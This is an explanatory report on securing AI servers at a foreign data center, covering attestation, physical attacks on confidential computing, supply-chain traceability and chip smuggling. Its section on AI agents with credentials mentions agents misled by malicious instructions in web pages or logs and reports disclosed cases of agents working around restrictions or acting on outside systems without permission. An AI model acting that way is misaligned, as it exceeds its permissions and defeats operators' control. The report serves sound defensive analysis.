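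NIST addresses this kind of risk in Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, finished in 2018. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should protect firmware against unauthorized changes, detect any that still occur, and recover from them securely. AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* stresses that the guidelines cover management controllers, storage and network controllers, and GPUs as well as boot firmware. A machine may need several roots of trust because its parts come from different manufacturers.

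AMI's summary gives three grades:

- **Protected.** Every critical device resists unauthorized changes, though it may not be able to repair itself fully.
- **Recoverable.** Every critical device can detect corruption and restore itself.
- **Resilient.** Every critical device meets all of the guidelines.

A buyer could require the top grade in a purchase contract. That grade would help against an attacker who replaces the firmware, but would not necessarily have prevented CVE-2024-54085, which was a flaw in AMI's own software. A resilient server might restore the flawed version after an attack, because that version carries a valid signature. For the same reason, the flawed firmware could match its reference value. Verifiers therefore have to stop accepting versions once their flaws become known, but operators need time to update first.

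Confidential computing reduces what an attacker can gain by capturing a controller. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's design is meant to keep data private even if an attacker reaches the GPU through the controller. The design does not protect availability, so the attacker could still switch the server off.

### Short-lived identities for programs

Programs also need to identify themselves to one another, such as when the job scheduler fetches data from the storage system or the gateway sends users' requests to the model. Developers have often given programs long-lasting passwords and left them in configuration files, where a thief can copy one and use it for months.

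A safer system issues each program a certificate that expires quickly. When a training job starts, an identity service checks that the server has passed attestation and that the program's hash is on an approved list. It then issues a certificate that might last an hour, and the program requests a new one before the old one expires. A thief who copies a certificate can use it only until it expires. SPIFFE, an open standard, defines a common format for the identities in these certificates.

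Short certificate lifetimes are less effective against an attacker who stays inside the program, because the program keeps renewing its certificate. They also make the site depend on the identity service. If that service is in the United States, a broken connection is as much of a problem as it is for a policy engine run from abroad, because every job in the Brazilian data center could lose its credentials within the hour. The model owner could put a copy of the service at the site, but the operator would then have physical access to the machine that issues all the identities.

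### Signatures on model files

A large model may occupy hundreds of files, so the owner signs a list of their hashes. The server recomputes the hashes before loading the model. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a one-terabyte model takes a little over eight minutes, so a busy site would benefit from hashing many files at once.

The signature shows that the files have not changed since the owner signed them. If someone had poisoned the training data before then, the poisoned model would still have a valid signature. An old version with a known weakness also keeps its valid signature, so the signed list should include a version number and the server should refuse versions that the owner has withdrawn. Signing does not keep the weights secret, and a stolen copy has the same valid signature as the original.

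### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, moving files or calling other programs. It needs credentials to do this in a data center, as human insiders do, and Guo and Tomlinson group the two together.

Letting an agent use an engineer's login is the easiest approach, but it gives the agent all of her permissions, including many it does not need. The agent's actions also appear in the logs under her name, so an investigator could not tell which of them had copied a checkpoint.

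An agent should have its own short-lived credential that records who is responsible for it, what task it has and when its permission ends. An agent that replaces failing disks could have access to the repair queue and the storage controls in one hall, but not to the contents of the disks. If it starts a second agent, the helper should receive no permissions that the first agent lacks. Otherwise a chain of agents could gradually acquire access that no person had approved.

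Attestation can show which model and instructions an agent started with, but it does not reliably predict what the agent will do. An agent may behave differently after it reads a web page or log file that contains a malicious instruction. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had worked around restrictions or acted on outside systems without permission, even though those agents would have passed an identity check. A credential with narrow permissions limits the damage an agent can do, and actions such as copying weights can require a person's approval.

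NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center proposed a project to show how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked for public comments. The paper sets no requirements, so a contract for a foreign site has to state its own rules for agents.

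### Old 1024-bit keys

These certificates and signatures depend on private keys that nobody else can work out. In RSA, one of the oldest signature systems still in use, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key and forge signatures.

On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit public challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), from PostQuantum.com, reports Weis's conclusion that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of data center GPUs. Factoring a 1024-bit key should take roughly 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, according to the standard formula for the running time of the best-known factoring method. The operator of an AI data center is therefore among those best equipped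 to break a 1024-bit key.

An attacker has to factor each key separately, so the most likely targets are keys that give access to many machines. A manufacturer's old firmware-signing key would be far more useful than the certificate of a single pump controller. Since 2014, NIST has instructed federal agencies not to sign with 1024-bit RSA keys, but long-lived equipment may still accept such signatures. Newer attestation systems are mostly unaffected. AMD's reports, for example, use a kind of signature that factoring does not break.

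A verifier should reject 1024-bit RSA keys, and an operator should replace them wherever the equipment allows. If a manufacturer has permanently fixed such a key in a device, the operator may have to isolate or replace the device. A 1024-bit signature on a log from 2012 also no longer proves the log's date, because someone could forge both today.

### What a passing report leaves open

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." If the model owner's own program has a bug that leaks the weights, the server will still pass every check.

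A report also doesn't show where a device has been, so buyers need separate records of each component's origin and handling. The chipmakers' reports don't show where the machine is now either, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). The model owner would need some kind of location check to know whether the server is really in Brazil.

The hardware's design may also be flawed, and outsiders have few ways to check it. NVIDIA has published few details of its system, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. They scanned about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers, small storage areas that software uses to configure the chip. With the protections on, 1,042 locations still returned values, and they could not tell what most of these were for. They also found that the operator's system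 could see some information about the commands passing between processor and GPU, and possibly change their order. They did not report extracting a model's weights this way, and they disclosed their findings to NVIDIA.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a more serious failure, using software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret could sign false attestation reports. A model owner may therefore want to exclude whole generations of processors, even when individual machines pass attestation.

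### Physical attacks and the foreign operator

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the machine. The best known is *TEE.fail*, named after trusted execution environments, the technical term for hardware-protected memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) monitored the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

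The attack defeated current protections from Intel and AMD. On an Intel machine with fully trusted status, the team extracted a key that let them sign false attestation reports. They then passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while running their programs unprotected. Placing the GPU's report inside the processor's report would not have helped, because they could forge the processor's signature.

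Another attack from 2025, WireTap, worked against older Intel systems. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that it also cost less than $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both chipmakers issued advisories but said their products are not meant to resist attacks that require physical access. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware. The weakness came from trading stronger encryption for the ability to protect more memory. Intel's earlier consumer chips had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and the server version had to protect up to a terabyte.

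The chipmakers' position is reasonable when the model owner trusts whoever guards the building. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. An intruder would have trouble getting both physical access and kernel control.

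*AMD SEV-SNP* describes a design that treats the company running a server's software as untrusted, but relies on the company with physical custody of the server not to attack it. In most clouds, the data center's operator fills both roles. Abroad, the operator may also answer to a government that wants the AI model. Guards and cameras keep outsiders away from the servers, but they don't protect against the operator, which employs the guards.

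A stolen signing key can be misused far from the machine it came from. Chuang and colleagues found that they could use their stolen key to sign false reports on any processor. Someone could buy one suitable server secondhand, extract its key in a private workshop, and pose as a protected server in Brazil. If the American company accepts any genuine Intel processor, it may send its decryption key to the workshop.

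The researchers suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure locations. RFC 9334 anticipated this idea, noting that physical possession makes many attacks possible and that owners may want to vouch only for their own devices. A list of accepted processors would stop the workshop server but would not keep the operator from attacking a listed processor, so the model owner would also need people or instruments at the site that the operator does not control.

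Some models may be too valuable for an ordinary shared site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models from the most capable states. These sites would have restricted physical access, fixed software, and hardware links that let data travel only one way. RAND says companies could build them with proven technology, but that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

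For an ordinary commercial model, a list of approved processors is more practical. To draw one up, the American company has to know which processors are in the Brazilian racks and who handled them on the way there.

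## Tracing a server from factory to rack

Before the server in Brazil reached its rack, a series of companies made, assembled, tested, sold and shipped its parts. The server maker knows what it assembled and the operator knows what it received, but most of the earlier history is in the private records of suppliers that neither the operator nor the American model owner deals with directly.

### Five properties that can come apart

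People often use "traceable", "genuine" and "untampered" as if they meant the same thing. There are five separate properties:

- **Provenance** is where a component came from: who made it, where and out of what. A memory module might come from a Korean factory that used a Chinese circuit board.
- **Chain of custody** is the record of who held an item at each moment between factory and disposal. If nobody can account for a server's nine days in a warehouse, the chain is broken, even if nothing happened there.
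- **Traceability** is the ability to reconstruct provenance and chain of custody from records that can be checked. If the memory maker keeps perfect records but refuses to show them, the buyer has no traceability.
- **Authenticity** means that an item is what its label claims. A worn-out chip that somebody has cleaned and relabeled as new is not authentic.
- **Integrity** means that nobody has made an unauthorized change. A genuine server with altered firmware has lost its integrity.

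NIST defines provenance more broadly, to include later owners, locations and changes. Treating origin and custody separately makes it easier to see which has failed.

An item can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the first buyer of a GPU quietly resells it. The GPU is authentic and unaltered, and its maker knows where it was made, but its chain of custody stops at the first buyer.

A motherboard can have a complete history and come from the company on the label, yet still be compromised. Suppose an engineer at a design subcontractor adds a malicious part to the drawings before the board's first record exists. The factory then builds the board exactly as drawn, each carrier signs for it, and all the documents match.

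### From wafer to rack

The companies vary, but the steps usually happen in the same order. A foundry, often TSMC in Taiwan, prints the GPU's circuits on a silicon wafer, which holds around 60 chips of the H100's size. Another company, such as SK Hynix in South Korea, makes the GPU's memory in stacks. A packaging plant mounts the chip and the memory stacks side by side on a common base, and a test house checks which packages work.

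A contract manufacturer then solders the GPUs and thousands of smaller parts onto boards. The server maker combines these boards with processors, drives and power supplies. A distributor handles the sale, freight companies carry the server to Brazil, and the operator's technicians install it.

| Handover | Usual record | Who signs it | Who can see it | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
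| Wafer fabrication | Lot and wafer numbers, process data | Foundry | Foundry and chip designer | One wafer becomes dozens of separate chips |
| Memory | Lot codes and test results | Memory maker | Memory maker and chip designer | The server's buyer rarely learns which lot it has |
| Packaging | A match between chip, memory and package numbers | Packaging plant | Plant and chip designer | The parts can no longer be examined separately |
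| Testing | Results, speed grade and device identity | Test house or chip designer | Chip designer; buyers can check the identity | Someone sells rejected chips instead of destroying them |
| Board assembly | Lot codes of parts, inspection images | Contract manufacturer | Manufacturer and server maker | Small parts have no serial numbers, and some may come from brokers |
| Server integration | List of installed components | Server maker | Server maker and buyer | The list starts with whatever parts arrived |
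| Distribution | Invoices and packing lists | Distributor or reseller | The companies on each side of the sale | A reseller opens the server to add or swap parts |
| Shipping | Waybills, customs forms, seal numbers | Exporter and carriers | Shipper, recipient and customs | The documents count boxes and do not describe their contents |
| Installation | Serial number and rack position | Operator | Operator, and the model owner if the contract says so | A technician records the wrong machine, or lies |

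Each company can generally see only the steps immediately before and after its own. The American company might obtain the last four records if its contracts are good, but it would have to ask NVIDIA for the first four, and NVIDIA has little reason to share them with a single customer.

Signatures also vouch for different things at different stages. A test house signs for a particular chip it has just measured, while an airline signs for a whole crate. Every shipping document can therefore be accurate even if someone has replaced a network card inside the crate.

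### Managing suppliers with SP 800-161

SP 800-161, NIST's main guidance on cybersecurity risks from suppliers, is written for US federal agencies, but companies can use it too. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the threats SP 800-161 covers as counterfeits, unauthorized production, tampering, theft, malicious hardware or software, and poor manufacturing. According to the guidance, these threats arise partly because buyers have a limited view of how suppliers develop and deliver their products.

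SP 800-161 treats weaknesses in logistics as seriously as weaknesses in a product. An attacker might intercept a shipment and modify it, or set up a fake supplier that looks legitimate. SP 800-161 asks an organization to imagine such events in detail, estimate their likelihood and harm, and choose controls that reduce the risk to a level it can accept. The controls include checking suppliers, inspecting components and requiring suppliers to impose the same duties on their own suppliers.

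Diamond and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before and installs them in a hurry, with some help from the reseller's technicians. The new servers are 25 percent slower than the old ones and contact foreign addresses where the company has no business. The reseller then finds counterfeit components in the servers and in its own warehouse, and a security firm finds malicious software. The purchasing, computing and security departments had each failed to check where the servers came from.

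SP 800-161 is a method for managing suppliers, so it could apply to every part of the Brazilian server, but it produces no evidence about any particular part. An operator could follow the guidance carefully and still be unable to tell whether a given memory module is the one the factory installed.

### Linking records between companies

NIST published *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, on September 9, 2026, as Internal Report (IR) 8536. The report describes a framework for linking suppliers' records across industries without putting them all in one central database. Companies would share the facts a buyer needs without revealing their trade secrets.

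*Supply Chain Traceability*, a July 2025 draft by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, describes a system in which a company writes a record whenever it makes, assembles, ships, receives or "employs" (puts into service) a product. Each record identifies the company, the site and the item. It has one timestamp for the event and another for when the company recorded it, so an investigator can see whether the record was written weeks later.

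Each record also links to the ones before it. A link contains the earlier record's address, a code for opening it, and a hash of its full contents. For the Brazilian server, the American company would start with the operator's "employ" record and follow the links back to the operator's "receive" record, the server maker's "ship" and "assemble" records, and then the records for each GPU. At every step, software would hash the record and compare its hash with the one in the link. If a supplier had rewritten the record, the hashes would differ.

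Linking records by hash makes old ones hard to change unnoticed, but it has three limits. If a supplier enters false information at the start, the hash will still be valid. The newest record has no later link to protect it, so its safety depends on whoever stores it. And only an identifier ties the record to the physical item, so moving a label from a good board to a bad one gives the bad board the good one's history.

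The draft's five events also don't cover the server's whole journey. Pease and colleagues left these parts for future work: splitting a wafer into chips, the steps of a shipment in transit, repairs, resale and disposal. Under the draft, a server could leave Taiwan in one record and arrive in São Paulo in the next, with no mention of the warehouses in between.

The framework could cover every part that has its own identifier, but adoption is voluntary, so it covers only parts whose makers write records. NIST planned to release sample software with the report, but its *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* stated that the software was still in final review. NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* describes a laboratory project to investigate how companies in different industries could exchange such data. The framework's design is therefore further along than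 the evidence that competing suppliers can make it work.

### Parts lists and platform certificates

A hardware bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product, ideally including the parts inside those parts. In 2023 a US task force of government and industry published a common format for these lists, with consistent names for components and suppliers. If researchers find a flaw in one model of network controller, an operator with good lists can identify every affected server in minutes.

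A bill of materials usually describes a product line. It may show that a server model uses a certain company's memory, but not which memory modules are in the server that reached Brazil. It is also a supplier's claim, so the buyer has to check it another way.

A platform certificate is a signed list of the parts in one particular machine. The process works like this:

1. After assembly, software at the factory reads the make, model and serial number of each listed component.
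2. The factory puts this list into a certificate, together with the cryptographic identity of a security chip in the machine.
3. The server maker signs the certificate.
4. On delivery, the buyer's software checks the signature and sends the machine a challenge that only the right security chip can answer. This stops anyone from attaching a good server's certificate to a different server.
5. The software reads the components again and reports any that differ from the list.

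If the owner later replaces a part, it can issue a supplementary certificate, called a delta certificate, to show that the change was authorized.

The certificate is only as reliable as the software that reads the parts. Many components report only a serial number, which a counterfeit can copy. Malicious firmware might also give the buyer's software a false list of parts. Attesting the firmware reduces this second risk, so the certificate check and firmware attestation work better together.

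### What NIST's prototype checked

NIST tested platform certificates on real machines in a project described in Special Publication 1800-34 (Diamond et al.). The project began with laptops, then added servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel, along with Seagate hard drives. The team showed how a buyer could check a machine on arrival and again while it was in use. For example, the team used Intel's tool to run acceptance tests on servers and continuous checks on laptops.

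Dell and HPE both store their certificates in the server, and their checks work without an internet connection. This suits a site abroad because a broken link or a new export order cannot stop the checks. Intel's method, by contrast, requires the buyer to download the factory's files from a website first. Dell keeps its certificate in the server's management controller, which also protects the matching private key. This is a weakness because the controller is one of the parts an attacker would most like to capture.

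Seagate's drives gave stronger evidence than a serial number. The testing software sent each drive a challenge, and the drive signed its answer with a key installed at the factory. The drive also signed a report of its firmware, which the software compared with reference values supplied to the team.

Diamond and colleagues call the work a prototype and warn adopters to expect gaps. One of the main programs, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), was meant only for testing and development. The project excluded protections that a customer cannot verify electronically. It covered only the step between the manufacturer and its customer, so it could not show what had happened to a component before the manufacturer received it.

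Intel's tool reads a server's boot firmware, motherboard, chassis, processor, memory modules, power supplies, drives and network devices. Its list does not include accelerators, which are usually the most expensive parts of an AI server.

| Part of an AI server | What these methods can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Motherboard, processor and memory modules | The make, model and serial number match the factory's list | Small parts soldered onto the boards, and copied serial numbers |
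| Drives | With Seagate's method, the drive is genuine and runs known firmware | Drives that cannot sign an answer |
| Accelerators | The chipmaker's own attestation can identify each one | The history of the chip and memory inside the package |
| Network cards | The expected device is present | Its firmware, unless another tool checks it |
| Power supplies | The reported details match the list | The circuits inside |
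| Cables, fans and cooling parts | Usually nothing | Almost everything |

A certificate could still improve the acceptance test at a foreign site. Technicians would no longer have to compare every serial number by hand, and the model owner could receive a signed result. Someone would still have to look for parts that do not report anything, such as an extra device wired between two connectors.

### Where the records run out

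Records are weakest for the earliest stages of the supply chain. Pease and colleagues point out that several layers of suppliers may separate a component's maker from the final buyer. A server maker knows who sold it a power supply, but it may not know who made the controller inside. NIST acknowledges on its project page that operators of critical infrastructure have limited ability to get trustworthy information about the components they depend on.

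Suppliers often have reasons to keep supply chain information private. A list of suppliers can reveal a company's costs, its production methods and which rival uses the same factory. Pease and colleagues report that manufacturers may restrict access to this information or charge for it. They propose sharing only a minimum set of facts, but a supplier and a buyer are likely to disagree about what the minimum is. An operator in Brazil that orders 800 GPUs probably can't press for more the way a cloud company that orders 100,000 can.

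Companies also describe the same item in different ways. A GPU might have a wafer number at the foundry, a package number at the assembly plant, a serial number at NVIDIA and a part number at the server maker. Matching these numbers requires a table that links all four, and there may be no single company that has the whole table. IR 8536 connects records that use different formats, but each industry still has to agree on its own identifiers and terms.

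Repairs make accurate records out of date. Suppose a site has 1,250 servers and replaces two parts a day, in servers chosen at random. After a year, about 44 percent of the servers will have at least one part that is not on the factory's list. If nobody issues delta certificates, the checking software will report hundreds of mismatches, nearly all from legitimate repairs, and the staff will learn to ignore the warnings. Returned parts also complicate the records, because a repair center may send back a different unit or one rebuilt from several.

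Some parts cannot be inspected without destroying them. X-rays can show the layout of a circuit board and the connections in a chip package, but they cannot readily show whether a few transistors among billions are malicious. To check that, a laboratory would have to strip the chip layer by layer, so it can examine a sample but not the chips that go into service.

Power and cooling equipment mostly falls outside these methods. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. A transformer usually has no security chip to answer a cryptographic challenge, and NIST's draft on AI data centers does not cover transformers. A buyer therefore has to combine physical inspection with the manufacturer's test records.

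### Documented, disputed and hypothetical cases

Counterfeit computer equipment is well documented. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment. Counterfeiters in China had altered older or discarded devices to look like new and more expensive models. The scheme was run for profit, and its devices reached hospitals, schools and the US military, where many failed or worked badly.

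Counterfeiters can also defeat technical checks. In 2020 the Finnish security company F-Secure examined two fake Cisco switches that had stopped working after a software update. The counterfeiters had bypassed the checks that should have rejected unauthorized hardware or software. F-Secure found no back door, but a spy could have used the same bypass to install one.

Tampering during shipment has also happened. An NSA document from 2010, published in 2014 after Edward Snowden's leaks, described how agency staff intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, added surveillance implants and sent it on. The attacker was the exporting state, so Brazil has as much reason as the American company to want a reliable chain of custody.

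The best-known story about altered servers remains disputed. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on motherboards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced such a board.

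Malicious circuits inside a chip are possible, but the public evidence comes from laboratories. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny hidden circuit that gave an attacker control after an unusual series of operations. There is no publicly confirmed case of such a circuit in an AI data center. Guo and Tomlinson name specific attacks on AI software suppliers, but they cite no specific incident when they describe hardware threats.

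This record supports routine counterfeit checks and close attention to shipping more strongly than it supports tracing every chip back to its wafer. Secret tampering is hard to find, so the shortage of confirmed cases does not show that it is rare, but it makes the benefit of expensive precautions hard to estimate.

### Is full traceability worth the cost?

An AI server contains thousands of parts, many of which cost a few cents. Recording a part's full history could cost more than the part itself. The records might also fail against the most capable attackers, who could corrupt a design before the first record or steal a supplier's signing key. Ordinary counterfeits can often be detected more cheaply. In Diamond and colleagues' invented example, the company noticed its fake servers because they were slow and sent strange traffic.

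In the same example, better traceability would raise costs by 20 percent and reduce the impact of an attack by 10 percent. Demanding more information about provenance would also raise costs by 20 percent but would reduce the impact by 20 percent. Changing suppliers would raise costs by 40 percent and reduce the impact by 80 percent. The company chooses the last two options and rejects the first. The figures are only illustrative, and buyers of AI chips have few other suppliers to choose from, so the most effective option may not be available to them.

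A sensible approach is to trace fewer parts more thoroughly, starting with those that can compromise the rest. A compromised management controller can endanger a whole cluster, so it deserves more scrutiny than a fan, which can overheat one server if it fails. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that accelerators, network cards, switches and their firmware add to what an operator has to trust. A reasonable first list would include these along with boot firmware, storage controllers and security chips.

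For these parts, a buyer could require an individual identity, a signed factory record, sealed transport and a new check after every repair. It could buy screws, fans and simple cables from authorized sellers and keep the lot numbers. If a defect appeared later, the lot numbers would narrow the search without a complete history of each part.

Some experts would be uneasy about this division. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, argues that companies and governments will have to verify the whole AI supply chain, not just individual components. An attacker who knows which parts a buyer traces will look for one the buyer doesn't trace. However, Brackett warns that defining the supply chain too broadly makes it harder to set priorities. The brief also finds no meaningful consensus on how to judge whether AI infrastructure is trustworthy.

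Any part that can read or change data, send signals, or stop many machines at once belongs on the first list of parts to trace, even if it costs two dollars. A small controller in a power supply may be able to shut down a rack, and a cable with its own electronics may be able to copy data.

Someone also has to pay for the extra records. The model owner benefits most from a clean management controller, but the operator usually buys the servers. IAPS suggests that the US government use export licenses and approvals of trusted buyers to discourage data centers from using Chinese components. This would give foreign operators a strong reason to ask suppliers where their parts come from. It could also raise operators' costs, and the host state may suspect that the rule is meant as much to protect American manufacturers as to secure the servers.

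## Diversion after sale and checks on where chips are

Diversion is the movement of controlled hardware, or access to it, to a buyer or user whom the exporting state has not authorized. AI chips have been diverted on a large scale, often after a sale whose paperwork looked ordinary. Complete factory records don't prevent this, because the buyer can resell a server after delivery without telling anyone.

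### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate. It concludes that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all AI computing capacity in China.

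Each smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI made one estimate of the total from chips leaving the supply chain and another from chips reaching users in China, then combined the two.

It based its diversion estimate on publicly reported cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling.

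For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Figures near the middle of those ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to roughly 146,000. Epoch AI's own calculation repeatedly drew random values from each range, producing a spread of possible totals.

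| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which reduces the spread even if both depend on weak assumptions. The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI estimates this share at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a 10 percent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 percent rate.

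Two cases, involving the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. If either turns out to be much smaller than reported, the diversion estimate will fall sharply.

Other estimates are similar, but they provide less support than they seem to because the estimates are not independent of one another. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk later calculated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

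Customs data are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices can also differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country.

All these figures count hardware that physically entered China. They leave out chips elsewhere that Chinese companies use remotely.

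### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment, *United States v. Liaw*, that accuses Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun of diverting AI servers to customers in China. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identifies Liaw as a senior vice president and board member of the American server maker, and Chang as a sales manager in Taiwan. US authorities arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang remained a fugitive.

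Prosecutors allege that the scheme involved about $2.5 billion in server purchases during 2024 and 2025. They say about $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to Converge Digest. They also accuse the men of using false records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers to mislead the manufacturer's compliance staff and US officials. Supermicro is not a defendant and put Liaw and Chang on leave.

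The allegations don't make clear how much of the hardware went to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only the $510 million there, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion did go to China. According to prosecutors, the company that bought the servers had no room to store or use so many. An inspector who compared the orders with a floor plan might have noticed the lack of space.

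On December 8, 2026, the US government added a Chinese executive, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case, AP's *Nvidia chip diversion* reports. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes Shao as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors accuse Shao of conspiring to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed. They do not seem to have won a conviction in the case yet.

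The new charge could lower Epoch AI's total. In April, Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases with different suppliers. If some of the same servers appear in both cases, it counted them twice.

### Megaspeed and what NVIDIA knew

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. NVIDIA had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for could be in a warehouse or with a lawful buyer, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China. US prosecutors are looking into whether Megaspeed took part in smuggling, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

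Some warning signs were visible much earlier. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that NVIDIA certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singapore company. About three weeks before the ownership change, the United States had blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers needed no license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

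NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other NVIDIA customers continued to supply it. A chipmaker cannot easily withdraw a buyer's approval if its other customers do not know about the change or do not have to follow it.

NVIDIA's public account of chip smuggling to China has changed. In May 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of it, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

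Huang said that NVIDIA had complied with export controls, that he did not know at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be held accountable for where NVIDIA's customers resold them. McGuire, who favors tighter controls, considers these answers evasive and notes that Huang did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, Gioino (2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that could show what the government had told NVIDIA.

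Even if Huang's account is accurate, it describes a serious gap in custody. Unless every reseller reports its sales, neither NVIDIA nor BIS will know which chips should be in which building.

### Counting chips on site

The most direct check is to visit the data center. During such a visit, which BIS calls an end-use check, an official confirms that the goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer is using them as agreed. In the early 2020s, BIS reported more than 1,000 of these checks a year worldwide across all controlled products. It does not seem to have published a figure for AI data centers, so its capacity to inspect them is unclear.

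As with newly delivered servers, an inspector can check a random sample. Suppose a Malaysian data center has bought 35,000 chips and 350 of them, or 1 percent, are missing. The inspector picks chips at random from the purchase records and asks to see each one. Each has a 99 percent chance of being present, so the chance that 300 are all present is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. Checking 300 chips therefore gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

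If only 35 chips are missing, the same 300 checks have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, and the inspector would need nearly 2,900 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent.

The calculation assumes that the purchase records are complete. An operator that supplies its own list can leave the missing chips off it, so the list should come from the sellers and customs. The inspector also has to identify each chip. The policy researcher Gregory Allen told a House committee in 2025 about smugglers who were warned of an inspection and put copied serial numbers on other equipment. Having the chip sign a random number is a stronger test than reading its label.

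The inspector must also choose the chips at random, without telling the operator in advance. If the operator knows which hall the inspector will visit, it can move chips there from another building. An operator with several sites in one region may be able to show the same chips twice, unless inspectors visit all the sites at once.

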